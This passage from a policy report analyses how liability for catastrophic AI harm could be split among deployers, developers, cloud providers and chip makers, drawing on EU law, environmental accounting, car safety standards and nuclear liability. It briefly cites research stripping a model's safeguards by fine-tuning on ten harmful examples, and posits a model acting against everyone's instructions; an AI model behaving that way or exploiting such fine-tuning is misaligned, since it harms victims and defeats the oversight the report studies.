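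It is also hard to prove who contributed what. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a chain in which one company provides the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it before a user causes harm. The paper suggests following the American Superfund law on polluted sites, which places the burden of proof on the companies that contributed to the pollution. It also points to the American vaccine injury fund, where about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government does not decide whether a vaccine was to blame. The excess from full charges could pay for a similar fund for AI instead of going back to the companies, but the companies would then be more likely to leave the market.

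### The EU Product Liability Directive

Joint and several liability for AI products will soon apply throughout the European Union under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A 1985 directive continues to apply to older products. An AI model released before the deadline could still come under the new rules, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification was a software update or the result of the system's own learning.

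The Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim full compensation from any one of them, and a company that pays can then seek recourse from the others under national law. A contract cannot limit what a company owes the victim, and a member state cannot cap it. Companies can still agree among themselves on who finally bears the cost. For example, a manufacturer can agree to waive recourse against a small software maker whose component it uses.

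The victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect or the link, provided the victim shows that it is likely. The victim does not have to work out how much each company contributed, which matters only when the companies claim from one another.

The Directive's categories do not match the four parties in this report. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an account of the EU's AI Act, identifies the relevant roles as providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. P1 builds and sells a product, so under the Act it would usually be a system provider. The Directive expressly treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and therefore clearly covers P1.

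The Directive very probably covers D too, although it does not mention providers of general-purpose models by name. It counts software as a product however a company supplies it, including through the cloud, and treats anyone who develops software as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective and the product's manufacturer agreed to its use. P1 chose to build its product on D's model, so a victim of a defect in the model could sue P1, D or both. D could escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of P1's product or from instructions that P1 gave D. Courts will have to decide whether these include the written instructions that P1 sends to the model with each request.

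D may also have a defence, because a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. Developers may well argue that nobody could have predicted what their model did, but the Directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

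K's position is less certain. The Directive does not apply to services as such, but it does cover a digital service that is integrated into or connected to a product, if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. K's machines fit this description because P1's product would stop working without them. But the preamble excludes internet access because a manufacturer does not control it, and a court might think that renting a computer is similar. K would clearly be covered if it sold D's model under its own name, since a company that puts its brand on a product counts as its manufacturer.

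C makes a physical component, so it would be liable for a faulty chip. But a chip that correctly runs a dangerous model is not defective, so C would rarely have to pay. A developer that publishes its weights as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds those weights into a commercial product is liable for their defects.

Even for P1 and D, the Directive would cover only part of a catastrophe. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. If attackers used P1's product to kill 60 people, the families could claim, provided the product was defective, and the attackers' role would not reduce what P1 or D owed. But if the attack did $1 billion of damage to a power company's equipment, the company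 would have to sue under national law instead, where it might need to prove negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims outside product liability but withdrew it on 6 October 2025 because Parliament and the member states were not going to agree, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

Internal use may also fall outside the Directive. If D runs an unreleased model only in California, it has not placed that model on the market or put it into service in the EU, and it could use this as a defence if the model attacked a hospital in France. D's and E's internal use accounts for 4 of the 10 units of risk in the example chain.

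## Dividing the risk into shares

Under a split share, P1, D, K and C would divide the risk of 4 on the pathway through P1's product. If they divided it equally, each would be responsible for 1. A regulator could then add up every company's account and get the true total of 10 without having to remove duplicates.

Shares also suit a risk budget. If the companies' limits add up to 10 and each company stays within its own limit, the whole chain stays within 10, however many clouds and chip makers there are. Limiting shares would also constrain K and C, which limiting only direct risk would not do.

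The shares add up to the correct total only if every company starts from the same estimate. Suppose P1 and D put the pathway's risk at 4 but K and C put it at 1. Their equal shares would be 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 2.5, and the regulator would see room for another 1.5 that did not exist. Shares also hide more risk than overlapping accounts do when a company fails to report. If P1 filed nothing, its share would be missing from the total, whereas with overlapping accounts D, K and C would each still list the whole 4. The regulator would therefore need an agreed figure for each pathway, and a list of the companies on it, before the companies divided the risk.

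### Equal shares and the cascade

Equal shares are the easiest to calculate, but they ignore how much each company can do about the risk. In the example chain, K and C would get the largest shares, 2.83 each, because both are on all four pathways. P1, which decides who can use its product, would get only 1.

A formula from environmental accounting gives smaller shares to companies further from the damage. *Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Lenzen, Murray and colleagues, 2007) addresses a problem with the ecological footprint, a measure of the land that an activity uses. Draft footprint standards required that both companies and consumers have footprints, that each footprint cover a product's whole supply chain, and that the footprints add up to the national total. No method can fully meet all three requirements. The paper relaxes the second, so each company accounts for only part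 of what happens in its supply chain.

Their example is a jar of food. A sand mine uses 8 hectares, the glass maker 0.4, the container maker 0.2 and the food manufacturer 0.2, for a total of 8.8. If these companies and the final consumer each reported all the hectares used up to their own stage, their reports would add up to 42.6. Under the shared method, each company adds its own use to what its supplier passed on, keeps half and passes the other half to its customer. The mine keeps 4 hectares and passes on 4. The glass maker adds its own 0.4, keeps 2.2 and passes on 2.2. The container maker keeps 1.2, the food manufacturer keeps 0.7 and the consumer gets the last 0.7. The five shares add up to 8.8, the total used.

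A company with several customers divides the half it passes on according to how much each customer buys, as the Centre for Integrated Sustainability Analysis at the University of Sydney explains in an information sheet.

### Passing risk back up the chain

Carbon emissions and land use mostly arise while a company makes a product, so responsibility for them can be passed from supplier to buyer with the goods. Misuse of an AI model arises at the other end of the chain, where somebody uses the product, so responsibility for it has to be passed back up to the suppliers. The mathematics in Gallego and Lenzen's *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility* (2005) allows for this, because the shares shrink with distance from the damage in either direction.

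Suppose that misuse of a deployer's product carries 100 units of risk. The deployer keeps 50 and passes 50 to the developer. The developer keeps 25 and passes 25 to the cloud provider, which keeps 12.5. The chip maker has no supplier in this chain, so it holds the last 12.5. In the example chain, D's and E's internal pathways would start with D and E:

| Party | Equal shares | Upward cascade |
|---|---|---|
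| P1 | 1 | 2 |
| P2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 2.5 | 3 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| K | 2.83 | 1.75 |
| C | 2.83 | 1.75 |
| Total (before rounding) | 10 | 10 |

The cascade seems fairer than equal shares because the companies closest to the use take the largest portions of each pathway. But somebody has to decide where each pathway starts. If 1 of the 4 units in P1's pathway came from the model acting against everyone's instructions, that unit would arguably start with D. D would then keep 0.5 of it, K and C would get 0.25 each, and P1 would get nothing. D and P1 would probably disagree about which failures were of this kind.

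### Mergers and value added

Mergers change the shares in a cascade. If the developer and the cloud provider in the 100-unit example merged, the deployer would still keep 50. The merged company would keep 25, down from the 37.5 the two companies had between them. The chip maker would get the remaining 25, double its earlier share, although it sold the same chips for the same purpose.

Companies could also use the rule to reduce their own share of the risk. Suppose the deployer set up a shell company to resell its product. The shell would keep 50 units and the deployer only 25, and the shell could go bankrupt after a catastrophe. Lenzen and colleagues found the same problem in their example of a jar of food, where adding an agent who only resold the food cut the consumer's share from 0.7 hectares to 0.35. They warned that a fixed 50:50 split encourages companies to break themselves up on paper.

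Their solution uses value added, which is what a company charges for its product minus what it paid its suppliers. Each company keeps a proportion of the footprint equal to its value added divided by its sales, instead of half. The container maker buys glass for $3.2 million and sells containers for $8 million, so it adds $4.8 million and keeps 60% of the footprint that reaches it. An agent who adds no value keeps nothing, so the consumer's share is 0.42 hectares with or without the agent.

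Suppose customers pay the deployer of an AI product $100 million a year. The deployer pays the developer $60 million, the developer pays the cloud provider $40 million and the cloud provider pays the chip maker $15 million. Divide the product's risk into 100 units. The deployer adds $40 million of the $100 million, so it keeps 40 units and passes on 60. The developer adds a third of its own sales, so it keeps 20 units and passes on 40. The cloud provider keeps 25 and the chip maker gets the remaining 15. Each company's share of the risk equals its share of the customers' money. *The raw material basis of global value chains* (2018) proposes essentially this rule for dividing environmental damage along a supply chain.

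Revenue is easier to look up than value added, but it counts the same money several times. The four companies' sales add up to $215 million, although customers paid only $100 million, and a merger removes the sales between the merged companies. The table shows each group's share of the 100 units before and after the developer and cloud provider merge:

| Formula | Deployer | Developer and cloud provider | Chip maker |
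|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25 → 33.3 | 50 → 33.3 | 25 → 33.3 |
| 50:50 cascade | 50 → 50 | 37.5 → 25 | 12.5 → 25 |
| Revenue | 46.5 → 57.1 | 46.5 → 34.3 | 7.0 → 8.6 |
| Value added | 40 → 40 | 45 → 45 | 15 → 15 |

Only the value-added shares stay the same when companies merge. Lenzen and colleagues proved this for a chain in which each company has one supplier and one customer. Real chains branch, as when K rents machines to both D and E, and a merger could still move some risk from one product to another.

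Value added is supposed to indicate control, on the theory that the more a company transforms its inputs, the more influence it has over the result. Some of the organisations that tried the method with Lenzen and colleagues objected that value added also reflects scarcity. In the AI example, a chip shortage might let the chip maker charge $30 million instead of $15 million while every other price stayed the same. Its share of the risk would double to 30 and the cloud provider's would fall from 25 to 10, although neither company's control had changed.

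The organisations also mentioned destructive industries that add little value. Lenzen and colleagues accept that these industries would have a small share, because they assign responsibility by influence, not damage. That reply is less convincing for AI. A deployer that put a simple website on somebody else's model, charged $100 million and paid the developer $95 million would have a share of 5, even if it never checked who its customers were.

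The formula also has problems with losses and free products. If the developer charged $60 million but spent $80 million on computing, its value added would be minus $20 million, so the formula would give it a share of minus 20 units and pass 80 units to the cloud provider. A developer that gave its weights away would have no sales to divide by, and D and E would have none for their internal use either.

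Dividing the risk in proportion to compute, the amount of computation each company uses, fails for another reason. The developer ordered the computation, the cloud provider ran it and the chip maker's processors performed it, so all three could claim the same operations. Compute can help to compare only companies in the same layer.

### How carmakers divide a failure target

The car industry already divides a numerical safety target among suppliers. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of car electronics, the carmaker works out what must not happen and how serious it would be. *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025) gives the example that a battery must not catch fire, a requirement in level D, the strictest of four levels. The carmaker is responsible for the whole system, and its suppliers work on the parts.

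According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), random hardware faults may defeat a level D safety goal at a rate of at most 10 FIT, or 10 failures per billion hours of operation. The limit for levels B and C is 100 FIT. At 10 FIT, a million cars that each ran for 8,000 hours would have about 80 such failures in total.

The same paper describes a ready-made control unit with a rate of 3 FIT, which leaves 7 for the rest of the hardware. The carmaker could allow 4 for the sensors and 3 for the motor. It sets these limits before the car is built, so a supplier whose part is too unreliable has to improve it or find another part of the system that can give up some of its allowance. The carbon formulas, by contrast, only divide damage after it has been estimated.

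Suppliers can do this because they have failure rates for their chips. Texas Instruments (2021) uses industry standards to calculate a chip's basic failure rate from its number of transistors or amount of memory. It also lists the conditions it assumes, including how the customer will use the chip, how much power the chip will draw and how many neutrons will hit it. Neutrons from cosmic rays can change the data in a chip, and the company assumes the neutron rate at sea level in New York City. The chip maker Infineon describes the last step, in which the supplier compares its calculated failure rate with the target.

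Each part also has a fixed job and fixed connections to the others, so a carmaker can check whether the supplier's assumptions match the car. Suppliers exchange detailed safety information to make this check possible, according to Design & Reuse's *Fundamentals of Semiconductor ISO 26262 Certification*. The parts' fault rates can be added to give a rough total because random hardware faults are rare and mostly independent.

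AI lacks most of these conditions. Even in cars, the 10 FIT covers only random hardware faults. *SISSA* (2024) notes that systematic faults, which come from design mistakes, are hard to express as probabilities. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that software does not wear out, so all of its faults are systematic and engineers have to assess them qualitatively. A flaw in D's model is also systematic. It is present in every copy from the first day and does damage when somebody makes the wrong request, which could happen at any time or not at all.

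Attackers make the problem worse. Neutrons strike chips at random, but a criminal who finds P1's product well guarded can try P2's instead. P1's failure rate therefore depends on how careful P2 is, and a regulator could not set the two companies' allowances separately.

The companies also share much less information than car suppliers do. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many AI developers reveal too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to verify their claims or assign liability. P1 sells the finished product, as a carmaker does, but a small deployer cannot make D hand over its test results. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation, because insurers lack data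 on how often AI causes losses and how large they are. Such a database would help to estimate common failures first, and catastrophes only much later.

### Sharing what one company cannot pay

The money owed after a catastrophe can also be split. Friedman (2025) proposed in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the leading AI developers should together pay any damages that one of them cannot afford. He took the idea from American state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

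Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating this from the developer's compute, its AI revenue and the number of parameters in its models (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses a comparable formula to set each bank's contribution.

Suppose D causes $50 billion of damage and can pay only $20 billion. Three rivals have risk scores of 3, 2 and 1, so they pay $15 billion, $10 billion and $5 billion of the remaining $30 billion. Under ordinary liability, the victims would not be compensated for that $30 billion. The rivals would also have reason to watch D, share safety tools with it and agree on common precautions. Friedman suggests they could insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and charge less to members with better safeguards.

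D might take less care if others paid for its mistakes. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay nothing until D has spent everything it has. D would then lose as much as it would today, and the change would affect only the victims and the rivals. He is not sure that this is always best, because bankruptcy might interrupt D's safety work or let a less careful company buy its assets. His alternatives include having the others start to pay above a fixed amount of damage, and treating their payments as loans that D must repay.

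His other answer is that safer companies would owe less, but that depends on the formula. If D doubled its spending on safety, its compute, parameters and revenue might not change, and then neither would its share. Friedman criticises rules that use a fixed number of parameters, because smaller models may become dangerous. A formula that counted parameters could go out of date in the same way.

The proposal covers rival developers, not the four layers of the supply chain. K and C would pay nothing unless they also developed leading models. It also relies on courts finding a developer liable, as Friedman acknowledges. Some catastrophes would be too large for the whole group to pay for. He mentions an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

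### How people divide blame

Courts often divide damages by asking a jury to give each party a percentage of the fault. Colorado passed a law in 2026 that will divide fault between developers and deployers of automated decision systems in some discrimination cases, starting in January 2027.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people do this. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and asked each to judge two of four invented accidents. Each accident cost the victim $100,000. In one, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which learned parts of the text and reproduced them for strangers, and the friend lost a book deal.

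The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the last phase, the participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and a calculator showed them the amounts as they chose.

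About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one accident. They did so most often when the company had contributed to the harm. The system was blamed in 40% of answers about the novel, compared with 10% of answers about an accident where it had given safe dietary advice.

When participants could no longer blame the AI, the company that made it took on less than the AI's full share in 71 (73%) of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. For the novel, for example, three participants had each assigned 10% to the author, 40% to the company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. One moved the whole 15% to the company. Another spread it roughly in proportion to the other shares, which gave the company 47%. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the author's to 25%. Some of the shortfall came only from rescaling the other shares, but in 27% of the answers that could be rescaled,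 the victim or user ended up with more than a proportional share.

People seem better at ranking the parties than at measuring their fault. The participants also said whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When two parties had both caused the harm by accident, and one got more yes answers to the other two questions, that party was given at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when two parties got identical answers, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance.

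Learning the financial consequences made little difference. Some participants saw rules with a threshold, such as one that can make a company pay everyone's share once its fault reaches 51%. In that group, 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who had not learned about a threshold. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect on its own, but together they moved the results slightly in the victim's favour.

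The accidents were far smaller than a catastrophe, and the participants did not discuss them as a real jury would. The company in each case had both developed and deployed the system, so the experiment does not show how jurors would compare a developer with a deployer. Nguyen and colleagues expected separate companies to divide the liability between them by contract. The experiment also did not include a cloud provider or a chip maker.

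American courts also have to reassign a party's share when it cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues found that the courts usually increase the other parties' shares in proportion. In one Californian case, two solvent parties with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80%. If the deployer in the 100-unit cascade went bankrupt, the same method would give the developer 50 units and the cloud provider and chip maker 25 each.

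### Incentives and funding

The main objection to splitting a risk is that a smaller share weakens a company's incentive to prevent it. This is why the even split between two parties in the previous section left a total cost of 42.5 instead of the best possible 40. In the cascade, the deployer would buy a safeguard only if it prevented more than $2 of expected loss for each $1 it cost. The threshold would be $4 for the developer and $8 for both the cloud provider and the chip maker.

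The environmental studies contain similar complaints. Lenzen and colleagues quote researchers on Canadian waste policy who argued that sharing responsibility among producers, users and taxpayers left nobody clearly responsible and weakened the pressure to prevent waste. A company in their trial had publicly accepted responsibility for all its upstream emissions. It feared that if a new method assigned some of those emissions to others, the sudden drop in its reported figure would make people suspicious. An AI company could likewise report a lower share of risk without making anything safer.

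Lenzen and colleagues see an advantage in sharing because it would give both suppliers and customers a reason to discuss improvements. That is an advantage over an account that assigns one of them no share, but if the companies' shares are small, their discussions might not lead to much spending.

Contracts could also undo a split. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which is campaigning for strict liability, claims that developers use their contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies. If the developer in the cascade used a contract to shift its 25 units to the deployer, the deployer would have 75 and the developer none. A regulator could forbid such clauses, but the developer might then recover the cost of its share by raising its prices.

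These problems matter less if the purpose of the shares is to raise money. Suppose a government wanted to raise $50 million a year to compensate victims and pay for inspections. Charging every company in full would raise several times that amount. Shares by value added would raise exactly $50 million, with $20 million from the deployer, $10 million from the developer, $12.5 million from the cloud provider and $7.5 million from the chip maker. Many governments already collect a value-added tax, so they have much of the information they would need. They would have to set a minimum payment for developers that make losses or give their models away.

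The companies' weakened incentives would not be a problem for a fund of this kind, as long as safety rules or full charges dealt with prevention separately. The fund would also not need an agreed probability of catastrophe, because the government would divide a known sum of money.

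## Charging the party best able to prevent the harm

Charging a single party avoids the weak incentives of a split charge, at least for the company that pays, and the accounts still add up to the true total. But the regulator has to decide which company to charge. Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, holds the "least-cost avoider" liable, meaning the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) recommend this principle as a starting point for AI in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers.

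### When one charge is enough

Charging both parties in full gave the best result in the earlier two-party example because both could reduce the loss equally cheaply. Suppose instead that the same effort costs party 2 a hundred times as much as party 1. Even if party 2 had to pay for the whole loss, it would stop at an effort of 0.01. The amounts are again in millions of dollars a year:

| Who pays for the loss | Efforts | Expected loss | Cost of efforts | Loss plus cost |
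|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1, in full | 1 and 0 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Both parties, half each | 0.5 and 0.005 | 44.95 | 1.26 | 46.21 |
| Both parties, in full | 1 and 0.01 | 39.9 | 5.05 | 44.95 |
| Party 2, in full | 0 and 0.01 | 49.9 | 0.05 | 49.95 |

Charging party 1 alone costs society only $50,000 a year more than charging both parties in full, and calculating a second company's bill every year would probably cost more than that. The regulator also collects no more than the expected loss of $40 million, so it has nothing to refund.

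The even split does badly here because it halves the effort of the only party that can do much to prevent the harm. The single charge and the even split both give 45 when party 2's efforts cost three times as much as party 1's. The even split is better below that ratio, and the single charge is better above it.

Charging only the wrong party, party 2, gives 49.95, which is hardly better than charging nobody. If the regulator knew that one party's costs were a hundred times higher but was unsure which party's, it would have to be about 76% sure of its choice for charging one party to beat an even split.

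Curl and Rozenshtein expect reasonable people to disagree about which party is best able to prevent a harm. In their example, an AI system gives false medical information and a user relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. There is no agreed list of what each precaution costs.

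### What each party can see and stop

C knows how many chips it has sold and to whom. Chips are physical goods whose computing power is easy to measure, and very few companies make the most advanced ones, so a regulator has few companies to watch. Curl and Rozenshtein put Nvidia's share of the market for AI chip design at 80–95%, and say that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of advanced chips. But the same chip can serve a medical laboratory or a weapons programme, and C usually cannot tell which, or switch the chip off later. Researchers have proposed chips that would let a regulator verify large training runs, but have yet to show that this is technically feasible.

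K bills its customers by use, so it already measures how many hours they run its chips and how much energy they consume. It can cut off a customer at once. K can see that D is running a very large job, but it cannot see what D is training the model to do. Closer monitoring might expose D's trade secrets. Officials could also abuse a power to cut companies off, for example by using it against firms the governing party dislikes.

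D decides how to train and test the model. A flaw that D leaves in the model can reach every product that uses it, so one repair by D can protect them all. While D hosts the model, it can read requests, block them and update the model. But D lacks context. A question about how a virus spreads might come from a vaccine researcher or from somebody planning an attack. If D publishes the weights, it can no longer see the requests or take the model back.

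P1 knows who its customers are, what it sells them and which tools its product lets the model use. It can check identities, limit a risky feature to approved customers and close a single account. It cannot retrain D's model, and a small company may not have the staff to monitor thousands of customers.

Because of these differences, Curl and Rozenshtein describe rules for companies further up the chain as blunter. Suppose P1 has 10,000 customers, P2 has 5,000, and one of P1's customers is planning an attack:

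| Party | What it could do | Who else would lose service |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Close the attacker's account | Nobody |
| D | Cut off P1 | P1's other 9,999 customers |
| K | Cut off D | Those customers, P2's 5,000 customers and D's own staff |
| C | Stop selling chips to K | Eventually everyone, including E |

D could also block only the attacker's requests and keep serving P1. But a filter strict enough to stop the attacker might refuse the vaccine researcher too.

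Blunt controls are still useful if P1 ignores a warning, or if the attacker is abroad and can't be identified. K can act without knowing who the attacker is. Regulators may also find it easier to enforce a rule on three large cloud providers than on thousands of deployers. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity.

The party that can prevent the harm most cheaply therefore varies from one pathway to another. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest looking to developers and deployers for unpredictable failures, and to the user for deliberate misuse, because the user chooses to do harm. Looking to the user works for fraud but not for a catastrophe, because a criminal who helps to kill hundreds of people cannot pay for the damage and a terrorist may not care about having to pay. The regulator would have to charge the company that could have stopped the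 user most cheaply.

In the example chain, the party best able to prevent the harm would probably be the deployer for misuse and the developer for the model's own failures. If 1 of the 4 units in P1's pathway came from the model acting against everyone's instructions, P1 would answer for 3, P2 for 2, D for 4 and E for 1, for a total of 10. K and C would answer for nothing, which would be a mistake only for risks they control. For example, if K guarded its data centre so badly that thieves could copy D's weights from it, K should answer for that pathway.

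### What experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously and can revise their answers between rounds after reading other people's reasons.

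Saeri and colleagues regard this mismatch as a form of moral hazard, because the people best placed to reduce the risks are not the ones who would suffer most. A charge on developers would make them bear more of the harm. However, the experts did not compare the costs of different precautions. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of who can act, who ought to act, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. An expert might therefore have rated developers highly because they ought to act, even if a deployer could prevent the harm more cheaply. The 24 risks also included unemployment and environmental harm, which someone else may be best placed to prevent.

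On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. They counted as a catastrophe, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Spread evenly, that is about 4.7% a year, or 47 times the risk budget in the example chain, although the budget uses a much lower threshold for a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues caution that the experts' figures summarise their beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

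### American rules on chips and rented computing

The United States already makes chip makers and cloud providers act as gatekeepers, but its aim is to keep computing power from certain countries, which is narrower than preventing catastrophes. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but until recently Chinese companies could apparently rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips.

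The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, responded in November 2026 with an interim rule, announced in its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its parent is headquartered in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo.

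The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running constantly at full speed, those chips would need a little over four years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in California's SB 53. Any restricted company that rents enough chips to train a leading model in a reasonable time would therefore exceed the limit. The limit would not stop a group from renting a few dozen chips to run a model that someone else trained and published.

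Under the rule, C has to ask about K's customers as well as K. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns suppliers that the government will presume they know of a prohibited use if a data centre refuses to provide this information. K's duties continue after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if K's data centre is abroad and K later starts to rent this much computing power to a restricted company, K needs permission even for chips it has already installed.

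BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority. But BIS maintains that a 2023 rule already banned such rentals to Chinese companies.

Direct sales to China have meanwhile become easier in some cases. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. Among other conditions, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and the buyer must screen its remote users. The government has also removed a control on models themselves. The November rule repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its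 export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

All these rules depend mainly on who the customer is and where it is based. If D is American, K can rent D as many chips as D wants without asking how D tests its model. A 2021 executive order sought to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, and a 2023 order added reports on AI training, but the government repealed that order in January 2025. In March 2026, Curl and Rozenshtein still described customer identification as "in flux". They listed a separate plan for cloud providers and their clients to report on security and safety tests as only proposed.

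### Duties by role in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and one catastrophe can involve several of them. D, as the provider of a general-purpose model, must document the model and give companies such as P1 the information they need to build on it. If the model is among the most capable, D must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. P1 is the provider of a high-risk system if its product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories, such as software for screening job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply, P1 will have to manage the system's risks and design it so that people can oversee it. A business that uses the product, which the Act calls a deployer, will have to follow P1's instructions, monitor the system and tell P1 about serious incidents.

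The Act has no separate role for chip makers or cloud providers. However, a supplier of components or services for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. K might have such an agreement with P1, but K would not have to assess the risk of what its tenants do.

A business that uses an AI system becomes its provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, though it normally still has to cooperate. This is close to a single-party charge that moves along the chain to whoever made the last important change.

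Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If D used 3 × 10^25 operations, P1 would have to use more than 10^25. The Commission acknowledged that few companies currently use this much. If P1 did, its duties would cover only its modification, unless the model posed systemic risk.

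The threshold of a third of the original computation is a poor measure of how much the risk has changed. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could remove the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. If P1 did this to D's model, P1 would be far below the threshold and would not become the model's provider. D could argue that it had done its duty because it had made the original safeguards properly. Neither might then be held responsible for the pathway.

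### Why nuclear suppliers do not pay

Nuclear law contains the best-known example of charging a single party. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for accident damage even if it was not at fault, and victims cannot sue anyone else, such as the companies that designed the reactor or made its valves. The operator can recover money only from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it or from a person who caused the damage on purpose. The operator must also have insurance or another financial guarantee, and many countries cap its liability.

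The rule was meant to spare victims and courts a long dispute among dozens of companies, and to conserve scarce insurance. Suppose an operator and ten suppliers could each be liable for the same $500 million accident, and each bought a policy to cover it. Insurers would have to set aside capacity for $5.5 billion of claims, although the victims could collect only $500 million. If only the operator needed a policy, the same capacity could cover eleven plants.

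Suppliers also wanted the protection, because a company that earned $1 million from selling valves would not want to risk billions. In 2010 India passed a law that let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. Most foreign reactor makers stayed away, and in 2025 India removed that right except where a contract provides for it.

The United States reaches a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which a supplier can still be liable in court but the nuclear plant's insurance pays on its behalf. If an accident costs more than the plant's own policy of $500 million, the owners of all American reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Friedman's proposal for AI developers to share one another's unpaid damages works much the same way.

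Exclusive liability has drawbacks when the operator cannot pay or when a supplier shares the blame. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company was the only company liable to the victims, and it needed enormous support from the government. General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi had supplied the reactors, but a Tokyo court dismissed a lawsuit against them in 2016. Reactor makers still have a reason to be careful, because a safety regulator has to approve their designs before anyone can build them. Most countries don't require a similar approval for AI models.

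### Exclusive liability for AI developers

Cristian Trout proposed an AI version in a 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) would be liable without fault for critical AI occurrences, which he defines as events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Their liability would be exclusive, like a nuclear operator's, and limited in amount, and they would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the causes of accidents, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, because they would lose heavily from a catastrophe. Insurance would also help pay for damage that a developer could not cover.

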